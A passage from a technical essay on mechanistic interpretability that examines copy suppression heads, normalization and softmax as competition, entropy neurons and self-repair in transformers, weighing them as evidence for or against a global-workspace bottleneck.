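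McDougall and colleagues suspected that these were copy suppression heads, which lower a predicted word that already appears in the text. If an induction head raises "Obama" and "Obama" appears earlier in the text, a later copy suppression head would attend to the earlier "Obama" and lower the prediction, without needing any information about the pattern itself. To test this, the researchers measured how much heads in several families of models lowered the correct name in sentences about Mary and John, and how much they lowered the continuation of a repeated sequence of random tokens. Among heads that lowered both, the two measurements were strongly correlated.

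Their explanation probably holds for L10H7, though a correlation across heads doesn't show that every anti-induction head works this way. When the team later measured copy suppression on ordinary text, they found heads that did either copy suppression or anti-induction, but not both. The result is perhaps most useful as a warning against studying a head on only one kind of input. A researcher would have concluded that L10H7 opposes indirect objects after testing it only on names, or that it breaks patterns after testing it only on random sequences.

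### Copying first, suppression later

If suppression corrects copying, it should appear in training once there is some copying to correct. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that copy suppression heads emerge after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes, so their appearance isn't specific to one training run. In *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026), Dahiya and Blondin looked more closely at the order in which copying and suppression appear. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training, and tested those copies on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John.

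For a period early in training, the models preferred the wrong name. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter version chose "Mary" over "John" only 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its general ability to predict text improved steadily over the same period. The dip also appeared in all nine additional 160M training runs checked, and it persisted with new names and new sentences.

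Dahiya and Blondin found a set of heads that copied the repeated name at this stage. When they replaced those heads' outputs with averages from sentences that had no repeated name, the balance shifted towards the right answer in every model, by 0.80 logits in the 160M model. They also substituted the other name only in what the heads read at the first "John", and the heads' contribution followed the substituted name. This is good evidence that the heads carry the identity of a name and don't just favour "John".

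L8H9, the head that most helps the fully trained 160M model, was almost inactive at the low point. It put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John" and lowered the name's logit by 0.03. A thousand steps later, as the model began to recover, the head put 85% of its attention there and lowered the logit by 1.3. By the end of training, it lowered the logit by 6.2.

The researchers then put L8H9's weights from the end of training into the early model, changing nothing else. The average lead for the right name rose from −0.75 to +0.85 logits, about 35% of the total improvement from training. The same operation recovered 68% in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. Because the transplanted head operated on the early model's own activations, those activations must already have contained much of the information it needed, but the early model lacked a head that turned this information into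 a subtraction.

The order fits the idea that suppression forms to correct crude copying, but Dahiya and Blondin say they haven't explained it. The training data might favour that order for some other reason. L8H9 also attends to "John" and lowers the wrong name, whereas L10H7 lowers "Mary", the right one. Nobody has shown that L8H9 responds to the prediction of "John", as copy suppression in the strict sense requires. It may respond to the repetition itself.

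An attention head can suppress a candidate because the rules of the task exclude it. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles, where every digit must appear exactly once in each row, column and box. Some of its middle-layer heads specialize in particular regions of the grid. If a column already contains a 7, a head that covers that column lowers the logit of placing a 7 in any of the column's cells. If the 7 is missing, the head raises that logit.

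Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three such heads with averages, one head at a time. The logits of illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the region that the head covered and fell slightly in a comparable region elsewhere in the grid. A head that excludes a 7 from one part of the grid therefore has little effect on other parts, and the heads can suppress several digits in several places at once. How strongly a candidate is suppressed depends on the combined effect of these separate local checks.

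### Larger and newer models

McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression heads in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but each had a much smaller effect than L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. They think larger models spread copy suppression over more heads. On the sentences about Mary and John, the Llama-2 models showed no clear division between heads that raised the right name and heads that lowered it. The name-moving circuit may therefore be specific to small models, although suppression also occurs in larger ones.

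Lists show suppression more clearly in models of this size, since a model that names several cities has to avoid repeating itself. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. The middle and later layers promoted all three answers, including those already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers then suppressed those answers, and the MLPs strengthened the suppression. The models also copied the country's name to the current position and later suppressed it.

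Yan and Jia measured whole attention layers, so they didn't identify individual heads like L10H7. They also relied on the logit lens, which they acknowledge is less reliable in early layers. But they found a sequence very close to the one in "All's fair in love and" in models about 60 times as large as GPT-2 Small.

Models can also avoid predicting a word without suppressing it. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions that contain "not". In Gemma 3-12B, the heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain" when the question contains "not", while some MLP neurons raise another capital, such as "Paris". The model mostly avoids raising "Madrid" in the first place, so it has less need to suppress it later. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found attention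 outputs that lower the excluded answer, but they contributed less than outputs that build up an alternative.

Models often fail to withhold support from an answer when the question is negated. Yoon and colleagues tested eight models on negated versions of questions the models had first answered correctly, and the models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The rates for two recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, were 52% and 40%. The researchers could examine the internal mechanism only in open models with up to 12 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether the strongest current models contain distinct negative heads or spread suppression too thinly for any single head to count as one.

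### What a suppressed word loses

In copy suppression, the amount L10H7 subtracts from the logit of "love" depends on how strongly the model predicts "love" and on whether "love" appears earlier in the text. "War" doesn't appear earlier, so the head can't attend to it. If earlier layers predicted "war" more strongly, "love" would become less probable in the final softmax, but there is no obvious reason for L10H7 to subtract more from "love". This differs from competition for access to a workspace, where a candidate's success should depend on the strength of its rivals.

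The head's one limited resource is its attention, which has a fixed total. If a model were about to repeat either of two words, L10H7 might have to divide its attention between them, and it would then suppress each word less than if that word were the only candidate. A strong rival would therefore give a candidate some protection, whereas in a contest for a place in a workspace it should reduce the candidate's chances.

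Copy suppression also lowers the scores of words that the model still goes on to predict. In the naming task, "Mary" is the leading candidate when L10H7 lowers its score, and it remains the top prediction afterward. The mechanism lowers whichever repeated word is ahead, whereas a workspace would amplify it.

Later heads can still read the suppressed word, because L10H7 writes only at the position where the model is making its prediction and leaves the representation of "love" at its own position unchanged. Most of L10H7's effect on the loss goes directly to the output, and only one layer of heads comes after it, so few later computations could lose access to information.

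Yan and Jia's experiments with lists provide more direct evidence. They blocked attention from the current position to the earlier answers and compared the MLPs' outputs with and without that attention. When the model could attend to the earlier answers, the MLPs suppressed those answers and promoted new ones. When Llama-3-8B is listing Chinese cities, "Beijing" can therefore help promote "Shanghai" in the same late layers that suppress "Beijing" as the next word.

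The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small come closest to controlling access to a word. They shift the name movers' attention away from "John" rather than lowering its logit directly. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with ones from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, the name movers copied "John", and the model preferred it by 3.16 logits. These heads therefore determine which of the two names is copied. But they control only one route to one output, and they still use information about "John" to block it. None of these experiments tested whether removing a suppressing head makes the suppressed word more available for an unrelated task, such as answering a question about John. If copy suppression only adjusts the next prediction, removing the head should not change the answers to such questions.

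## Normalization and softmax as forms of competition

Normalization and softmax make each value depend on all the others, because both divide by a quantity computed from all the values. A copy suppression head, by contrast, lowers one word's score without changing the scores of rival words. Division by a shared quantity is also a standard explanation in neuroscience of how neurons compete.

### Divisive normalization in the brain

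Neuroscientists proposed divisive normalization in the early 1990s to explain some odd behaviour in the primary visual cortex (V1), where many neurons respond to stripes of a particular orientation. A neuron that prefers vertical stripes barely responds to horizontal ones. But if an experimenter lays horizontal stripes over vertical ones, the neuron's response to the vertical stripes falls. The horizontal stripes give this neuron almost no input, so they must be acting on it through other neurons. The proposal was that each neuron's input is divided by the combined input of a pool of neurons, including those that prefer other orientations:

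$$R_j = \gamma\,\frac{D_j^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_k D_k^{\,n}}$$

Here $D_j$ is the input that drives neuron $j$, $R_j$ is its response, and the sum runs over the pool. The constant $\gamma$ sets the maximum response, and $\sigma$ determines how strong the input must be before the response levels off. The exponent $n$, which averages about 2 in V1, exaggerates the differences between inputs.

Suppose three neurons have inputs of 3, 2 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, with $\gamma = 1$, $n = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$. (*Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* uses the same proportion, giving $\sigma$ as about 0.1 in V1 for inputs between 0 and 1.) The denominator is 1 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 15, so the responses are 0.60, 0.27 and 0.07. If the second input rises from 2 to 4, the denominator becomes 27 and the first neuron's response drops to 0.33, though its input is still 3.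 *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* calls this competition, because the response of the whole population scales the response of each unit.

The exponent controls how one-sided the competition is. With $n = 1$, the original inputs give 0.43, 0.29 and 0.14. With $n = 8$, they give 0.96, 0.04 and almost nothing. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, which models how a simple network perceives quantity, uses the exponent to move between linear normalization and winner-take-all. Recordings from V1 show both outcomes. When two overlapping sets of stripes have similar contrast, the population's response is close to an average of the two, and when one has much higher contrast, the response mostly reflects that one. In the formula, the weaker stripes still contribute to the response, because a positive input is never reduced to zero.

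Researchers have since fitted the same equation to the fruit fly's sense of smell, the retina and neurons that encode the value of an eye movement, and have extended it to model visual attention. The computation is common in the brain, and most places where it occurs have nothing to do with a global workspace.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

According to *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), transformers mainly use two kinds of normalization, LayerNorm and RMSNorm. For a vector $x$ with $H$ entries, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they are:

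$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2}} + b_i \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_k x_k^2}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the entries, and $g$ and $b$ are learned vectors. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proposed RMSNorm on the hypothesis that LayerNorm works because it rescales, and that subtracting the mean is unnecessary.

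The table shows the result of applying each operation to the same three numbers, with $g = 1$ and $b = 0$, before and after raising the second number from 2 to 4.

| Operation | Inputs 3, 2, 1 | Inputs 3, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Divisive normalization ($n = 2$, $\sigma = 1$) | 0.60, 0.27, 0.07 | 0.33, 0.59, 0.04 |
| LayerNorm | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 0.27, 1.07, −1.34 |
| RMSNorm | 1.39, 0.93, 0.46 | 1.02, 1.36, 0.34 |
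| Softmax | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 |

In every row, the first output falls because the second input rose. RMSNorm is especially close to the brain's version of normalization. Squaring its outputs and dividing them by 3 gives 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, the same values that divisive normalization gives with $n = 2$ and $\sigma = 0$. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) identifies the subtraction in LayerNorm as the difference between normalization in machine learning and in the brain. This difference may not be deep, since *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives a mathematically equivalent way to replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm wherever LayerNorm directly follows a linear layer.

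The missing $\sigma$ matters more. If the three inputs shrink to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, divisive normalization gives responses of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01, but RMSNorm again gives 1.39, 0.93 and 0.46 because it rescales every vector to the same length. A faint stimulus can therefore leave a whole population of neurons in the brain nearly silent, whereas a transformer's normalization scales faint patterns up and strong ones down.

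### A pool that isn't made of rivals

In a residual stream, a candidate corresponds to a direction that usually involves many entries, whereas the table treats each of its three inputs as a candidate. Normalization divides by the size of the whole vector, including the parts irrelevant to the choice between candidates. *Normalizing the Normalizers* (2016) treats layer normalization and divisive normalization as members of one family that differ in their pools. The pool is the whole layer in layer normalization and a neuron's neighbours in divisive normalization.

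Suppose the stream has a component of 3 along candidate A's direction, 2 along B's, and 6 along a direction that tracks the number of characters in the current line. If the three directions are at right angles, the vector's length is

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2 + 6^2} = 7$$

Dividing by the vector's length leaves A at 0.43 and B at 0.29. Removing the character count would raise A to 0.83, while removing B would raise it only to 0.45. Contents therefore compete for a share of a fixed length, but the one that reduces A most here is the character count, which is bookkeeping rather than a rival candidate. A rival could even increase A's share if its vector points partly against the rest of the stream, because adding it can shorten the total and so enlarge everything else after division.

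The division also leaves the ratio between A and B at 3 to 2, whereas an exponent of 2 in the brain's formula would make it 9 to 4. At the final normalization, the same divisor applies to every logit, so logits of 6 and 4 might become 3 and 2, but their order doesn't change. LayerNorm allows a small exception, because the learned vector $b$ adds a fixed amount to each word's logit after the division. If the division shrinks the other differences enough, those fixed amounts could change the order. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, has no such term.

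Normalization usually acts only on the copy of the residual stream that a layer reads, so it removes nothing from the stream itself. Because the scaling depends on everything in the stream, a candidate that reaches one layer weakly can reach a later layer more strongly once the stream's other contents have changed. For the same reason, an ablation rescales whatever remains.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested how much GPT-2 depends on this shared divisor. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average in one normalization step after another, training the model briefly after each replacement, until no divisor depended on the input. On a filtered set of texts, the four GPT-2 models had a loss only about 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model. Dividing by the size of the stream therefore can't be essential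 to how GPT-2 chooses between words, although the extra training may have helped the models find other ways to do the same job.

The models did become more confident in their predictions. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the output (a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability) fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well. The largest model's average loss on an unfiltered data set rose from 2.4 to 130, apparently because it was extremely overconfident on a few texts. The same experiments also showed that the usual shortcut for measuring direct effects, treating the final divisor as a constant, can be inaccurate. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small, the estimates were off by an average of 49% of the true effect.

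### Softmax and temperature

Softmax at the output resembles divisive normalization more closely in one respect, because its pool does consist of rivals, namely all the tokens in the vocabulary. The resemblance becomes exact with a temperature $T$, a positive number by which the user of a model can divide the logits:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{L_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{L_v/T}} = \frac{(e^{L_w})^{1/T}}{\sum_v (e^{L_v})^{1/T}}$$

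The right-hand side is the brain's normalization equation with $e^{L_w}$ as the input, $1/T$ as the exponent, $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma = 0$, so lowering the temperature raises the exponent. For logits of 3, 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 gives probabilities of 51%, 31% and 19%, and a temperature of 1 gives 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and 2%, and at 0.1 the largest logit gets more than 99.99%. As the temperature approaches zero, the output approaches winner-take-all, and as it grows, the probabilities approach equality, but their order never changes.

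Since $\sigma$ is zero, the probabilities add up to one even when the model has no good candidate. Words therefore compete for a fixed total, and one can gain probability only if others lose it. But at any temperature above zero, every word keeps some probability. At a temperature of 1, a word whose logit is 10 below the leader's still has about 1/22,000 of the leader's probability. This competition also doesn't affect the layers, because softmax computes the output probabilities at the end of the forward pass and no attention head or MLP uses them as input.

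Only the next step, decoding, picks a single winner. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so the second candidate above would be chosen about one time in four at a temperature of 1. Before sampling, many systems eliminate some candidates in code outside the network, using methods that *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) describes as ad hoc. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ likeliest tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. With $k = 2$, the third candidate is removed and the other two probabilities become 73% and 27%.

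### Entropy neurons

The final normalization divides every logit by the same number, so a model can use it as a softmax temperature. In the example with components of 3, 2 and 6, suppose the unembedding matrix ignores the direction that holds the 6, and the learned weights multiply everything by 7. The logits of A and B are then 3 and 2, and softmax over the two gives A 73%. Without the 6, the logits would be 5.8 and 3.9, and A would have 87%. A neuron that writes only along the ignored direction makes the model less confident without favouring either word.

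Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that real models have neurons that act largely through the final normalization. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last MLP with large output vectors but hardly any direct effect on the logits. Gurnee and colleagues had named them entropy neurons, but how they worked was unclear. Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero, and that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those dimensions. To test whether the neurons act through normalization, the team set each neuron's activation to its average, once letting the final normalization's divisor change and once holding it fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference to the effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons, but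 it made the effect of the six entropy neurons much smaller. The team found similar neurons in several other model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

When GPT-2 Small reads a 100-token passage twice, its predictions become very confident the second time, because induction heads predict that the passage will continue as before. One entropy neuron also becomes more active during the second reading. Preventing its activity from rising above its first-reading average cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Disabling the strongest induction heads reduced the neuron's activity, so it seems to respond to their output. Like the copy suppression head L10H7, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse and limits the damage from confident mistakes, but it doesn't single out the repeated word.

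Later work supports this mechanism but raises doubts about whether entropy neurons are neutral between candidate answers. Baroni and colleagues found that ablating the three main entropy neurons no longer changed the loss in the version of GPT-2 Medium with fixed divisors. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and replaced the entropy neurons' activations with averages. When Phi-1.5 had originally given an answer that came from neither the prompt nor memory, it switched to the prompt's answer in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Only 0.4% of its answers from memory switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets. Comparable shifts in three other models ranged from 2% to 6.2%, although the overall effect in Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B was less clearly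 distinct from that of random neurons.

These shifts are small, but pure rescaling shouldn't produce any, because Tighidet and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which dividing all the logits by the same number can't change the winner. Either the fixed amounts that LayerNorm adds changed the winner in some close cases, or the neurons also write a little into the logits of particular words. The second explanation is likelier for Llama-3-8B, where the shift was largest and normalization adds no fixed amounts. Entropy neurons barely favour any word, but even a small effect can change the winner when the top logits are close.

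### The chosen token as a broadcast winner

Decoding is the strongest case for global winner-take-all competition in a language model. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", "Canberra" has a probability of 73% and "Sydney" 27%, and sampling happens to pick "Sydney". The model then uses the embedding of "Sydney" as the input at the next position. This vector is the same whether "Sydney" had a probability of 27% or 99%, and it contains no information about the probability of "Canberra". From then on, every layer at every later position can draw on it, and it influences which token is selected next.

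*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, a 2024 paper, tracked how the likely final answer changes as a model writes and found single tokens that flipped GPT-3.5 from low to high confidence in an answer. Dehaene and Naccache regard producing successive tokens as a loop that partly makes up for the lack of recurrence within the forward pass.

But the analogy is weak on capacity, because new content in the workspace is supposed to displace the old, whereas a new token joins all the previous ones. Dehaene and Naccache point out that even tokens from far back remain jointly available to attention. After 100 steps, the text contains 100 winners, many of them words like "the" and "of". *A Case for AI Consciousness* also describes a third step after uptake and broadcast, in which the workspace integrates and manipulates what it has taken up. The text only stores tokens, and any integration happens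 in the layers that process it.

The more serious objection is that losing candidates remain available, because attention at later positions can still read the internal states that supported "Canberra". But if the model later corrects itself, that doesn't prove it used those states, because it could work out the capital again from the question. A convincing test therefore needs content that appears nowhere in the text.

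*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports evidence of this kind from Anthropic's Claude models. In one experiment, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's answer and then asked about it. The model dismissed the word as an accident. When they also added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have drawn on its earlier internal states. The ability is inconsistent and was clearest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

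The written token has a strong advantage in these states, but the model's other representations can override it. In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then started its answer with the option it had rejected. Right after those words, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens readout, yet the model argued for the supplied option in 88% of cases. When the supplied words were a factual error or gave a third person an obviously wrong preference, the model argued for them only 3% of the time.

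Only the chosen token enters at the bottom of the stack, where even the first layer at later positions can use it. Information about the other candidates is available only to layers above the one that produced it, because attention in each layer reads earlier positions at the same depth. If support for "Canberra" first appears in the output of layer 20, only layers 21 and above can read it at later positions. If "Canberra" is not chosen, the lower layers cannot use it unless the model works it out again.

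## Self-repair as evidence against a single bottleneck

In global workspace theory, content must pass through a bottleneck before the rest of the system can use it. One way to look for a bottleneck in a transformer is to remove components and see when the model fails. But a model can often lose a component that seemed important and still give almost the same answer, because later components make up for part of the loss within the same forward pass. This effect, called self-repair, seems to count against a bottleneck, since a channel that every candidate must use should be hard to replace.

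### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between two changes that follow an ablation:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next word's logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect on that logit. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0. Ablation reduces this to about zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −2.0. If nothing else changed, the logit would also fall by 2.0. If the logit falls by only 0.8, self-repair is −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2, or 60% of the head's direct effect. A negative value for a head like this would mean that later components contributed less to the logit without it, which Rushing and Nanda don't count as self-repair.

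The formula covers only one word's logit. If the head also supplied information that later layers use for other purposes, that information could be missing even when the logit has fully recovered.

### From backup heads to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair while checking their circuit for sentences about Mary and John. They ablated all three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, and were surprised to find that the model's logit lead for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy names. The team identified the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and two favour "John".

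*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this handover in more detail. On its version of the task, ablating the name movers reduced the lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs prevented that rise and reduced the lead by about another 0.6. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

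Wang and colleagues guessed that backups form because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with its outputs on other prompts, then recalculated the direct effect of every later layer.

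In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the answer and left the other attention layers almost unchanged. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. They also found that some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading word, and lower it less after an ablation. For layers in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

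Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and focused on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original direct effect, so the model gave the right word a higher logit without the head than with it.

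### One figure, several causes

Some self-repair occurs because a suppressing head has less to suppress. Once the name movers no longer raise "Mary", for example, L10H7 lowers it less. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 and the other negative head, L11H10, account for 39% of the self-repair that follows the loss of the name movers. The backups, by contrast, attend more to "Mary" and copy it once the name movers are gone. The name movers seem to inhibit them mostly through something other than the prediction of "Mary", since removing that word's unembedding direction from the name movers' signal made little difference to most of the backups.

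Normalization can repair a logit without any head or neuron changing its output. A head's output usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it tends to shorten the stream. The final normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If the divisor is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, and no later component reads the head's output, Rushing and Nanda show that

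$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the word's logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 2.0 and $S/S'$ is 1.05. The logit then changes by 0.6 − 2.1 = −1.5 instead of −2.0, so rescaling alone has repaired 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they had to cap extreme values to get a usable figure and regard it as a rough indication.

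Neurons that erase what earlier components have written can also produce self-repair. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a word's logit and some later neurons respond by subtracting 1.2, for a net gain of 0.8. Ablating the head leaves the neurons with nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.8. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. They found that a few neurons often account for much of the self-repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in its last MLP, yet the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

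The formula gives the anti-erasure example a self-repair of 1.2, the same as if a backup head had gone from contributing nothing to contributing 1.2. The backup head would be a second route to the answer, but in the anti-erasure example nothing has replaced the lost head, and later components have only stopped counteracting its output. A self-repair score is therefore weak evidence about bottlenecks unless the researcher also finds out which later components changed and how.

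### Learned, or a by-product?

Models don't lose components in ordinary use, so it's puzzling that they would learn to compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor having backups. Rushing and Nanda prefer the iterative inference hypothesis, under which many components update the residual stream according to what it still lacks. A late head that can copy names will then copy "Mary" if no earlier head has done so. In support, they report that the backup heads copy names on some ordinary text without any ablation, and start to do so in the naming task if they receive the residual stream as it was when the name movers read it. However, the induction heads that continue repeated patterns don't seem to have replacements, although that observation is anecdotal.

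More recent work suggests that much self-repair comes from components that already oppose each other in the intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. The cosine similarity between the two outputs averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Models learn this pattern during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of its training, but it appeared by 21% and kept strengthening.

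Patrawala and colleagues then varied the strength of one layer's output as the next layer received it. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more, and weakening it reduced the opposition. When they removed it entirely, the next layer's output could even point in the same direction as the missing one. Self-repair may therefore result from ordinary correction between layers when the output to be corrected is missing. This can't be the only explanation, because GPT-2 repairs itself without showing this pattern between neighbouring layers.

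Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the researchers call the core, carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they moved it gradually from its normal value towards its value for a matching statement with the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict:

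$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the core has its normal value, 0 when it favours neither verdict and −1 when it has the opposite statement's value. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means the component helps more as the core helps less. For example, if $\text{own}_r$ is 0 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5, the component lowers the right verdict by 0.5 in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$), contributes nothing at $\lambda = 0$ and raises the right verdict by 0.5 when the core supports the wrong one ($\lambda = -1$).

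The responses were close to straight lines, whereas a spare that switched on only after a failure would stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Of 81 later components, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a reliably positive one. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than expected from Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The methods probably account for some of that gap, because swapping in output from unrelated text usually shortens the residual stream, while swapping in a value from an almost identical sentence doesn't necessarily do so.

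This is good evidence that self-repair often needs no emergency response. It is weaker evidence for a single explanation, since it comes mainly from one task and from components the researchers chose because their outputs promote or suppress words about truth. But Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in GPT-2 Small's naming task, and seven responded in the same way, all with negative slopes. That fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups respond more strongly as more name movers are removed.

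The backups do more than stop opposing the answer, however. They already increased the score for "Mary" a little before the ablation, and their contribution roughly tripled after it. The name movers normally limit their contribution, which is a kind of competition, but it is between heads that would write the same name rather than between "Mary" and "John".

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the naming task increased the self-repair of L9H9, one of the name movers. It suggests that the number of backup heads may have grown, but describes these results as preliminary.

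### Does compensation rule out a bottleneck?

The argument against a single bottleneck is that a model with one would fail without the bottleneck's components, but models compensate when researchers remove their components.

The second premise is only partly true. Compensation in the Chinchilla model was incomplete, and ablating its early attention layers had large effects on the output. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues could remove almost any single MLP without much harm to the naming task, but not the first. Some of the compensation also comes from rescaling and anti-erasure, which provide no alternative route. The experiments mostly measured the next word's logit, and McGrath and colleagues say their results don't settle whether the later attention layer also replaces information that the ablated layer would have supplied to the rest of the model.

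The first premise is the weaker of the two, because it assumes that a bottleneck must consist of particular components. A bottleneck can also be a representation that many components can write to. In GPT-2 Small, for example, everything that affects the next word has to pass through one vector of 768 numbers at the last position, which the unembedding matrix reads. Three name movers and eight backups can all write "Mary" into that vector, so the model can still predict "Mary" after several of them are removed, but the vector remains the only route to the output. This shows that a model can have both self-repair and a bottleneck, although the vector isn't a workspace, because only one component reads it.

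A workspace in the middle layers could be a limited set of directions that many heads write to and many others read from. Ablating one head would then show whether other heads also write to the workspace, but not how much it can hold. Components can also be replaceable one at a time but necessary together. When Wang and colleagues removed every MLP in GPT-2 Small except the first, the model could no longer do the naming task.

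The first premise would also be a problem for the theory's account of the brain. Mashour and colleagues describe the workspace as a network of neurons spread over many areas, so losing a few neurons shouldn't destroy it. People often regain some abilities after a stroke as undamaged areas take over part of the work, and nobody treats this as proof that attention has no limit. The comparison is loose because recovery from a stroke usually takes weeks or months and involves learning, whereas self-repair in a transformer happens in one forward pass with fixed weights. But in both cases, the ability to replace a part is weak evidence about whether the whole has a limited capacity.

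Self-repair counts against a narrower claim, that one attention head or one attention layer is the only gateway for an answer. The name movers looked like such a gateway until Wang and colleagues removed them and found that other heads compensated. To test for a bottleneck in the representation, a researcher would have to block the suspected directions for every component that writes to them and see whether many unrelated tasks fail together. Ablating the heads that broadcast J-space contents would be a step towards this, but those heads may have backups too.

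### When an ablation seems to show that a candidate lost

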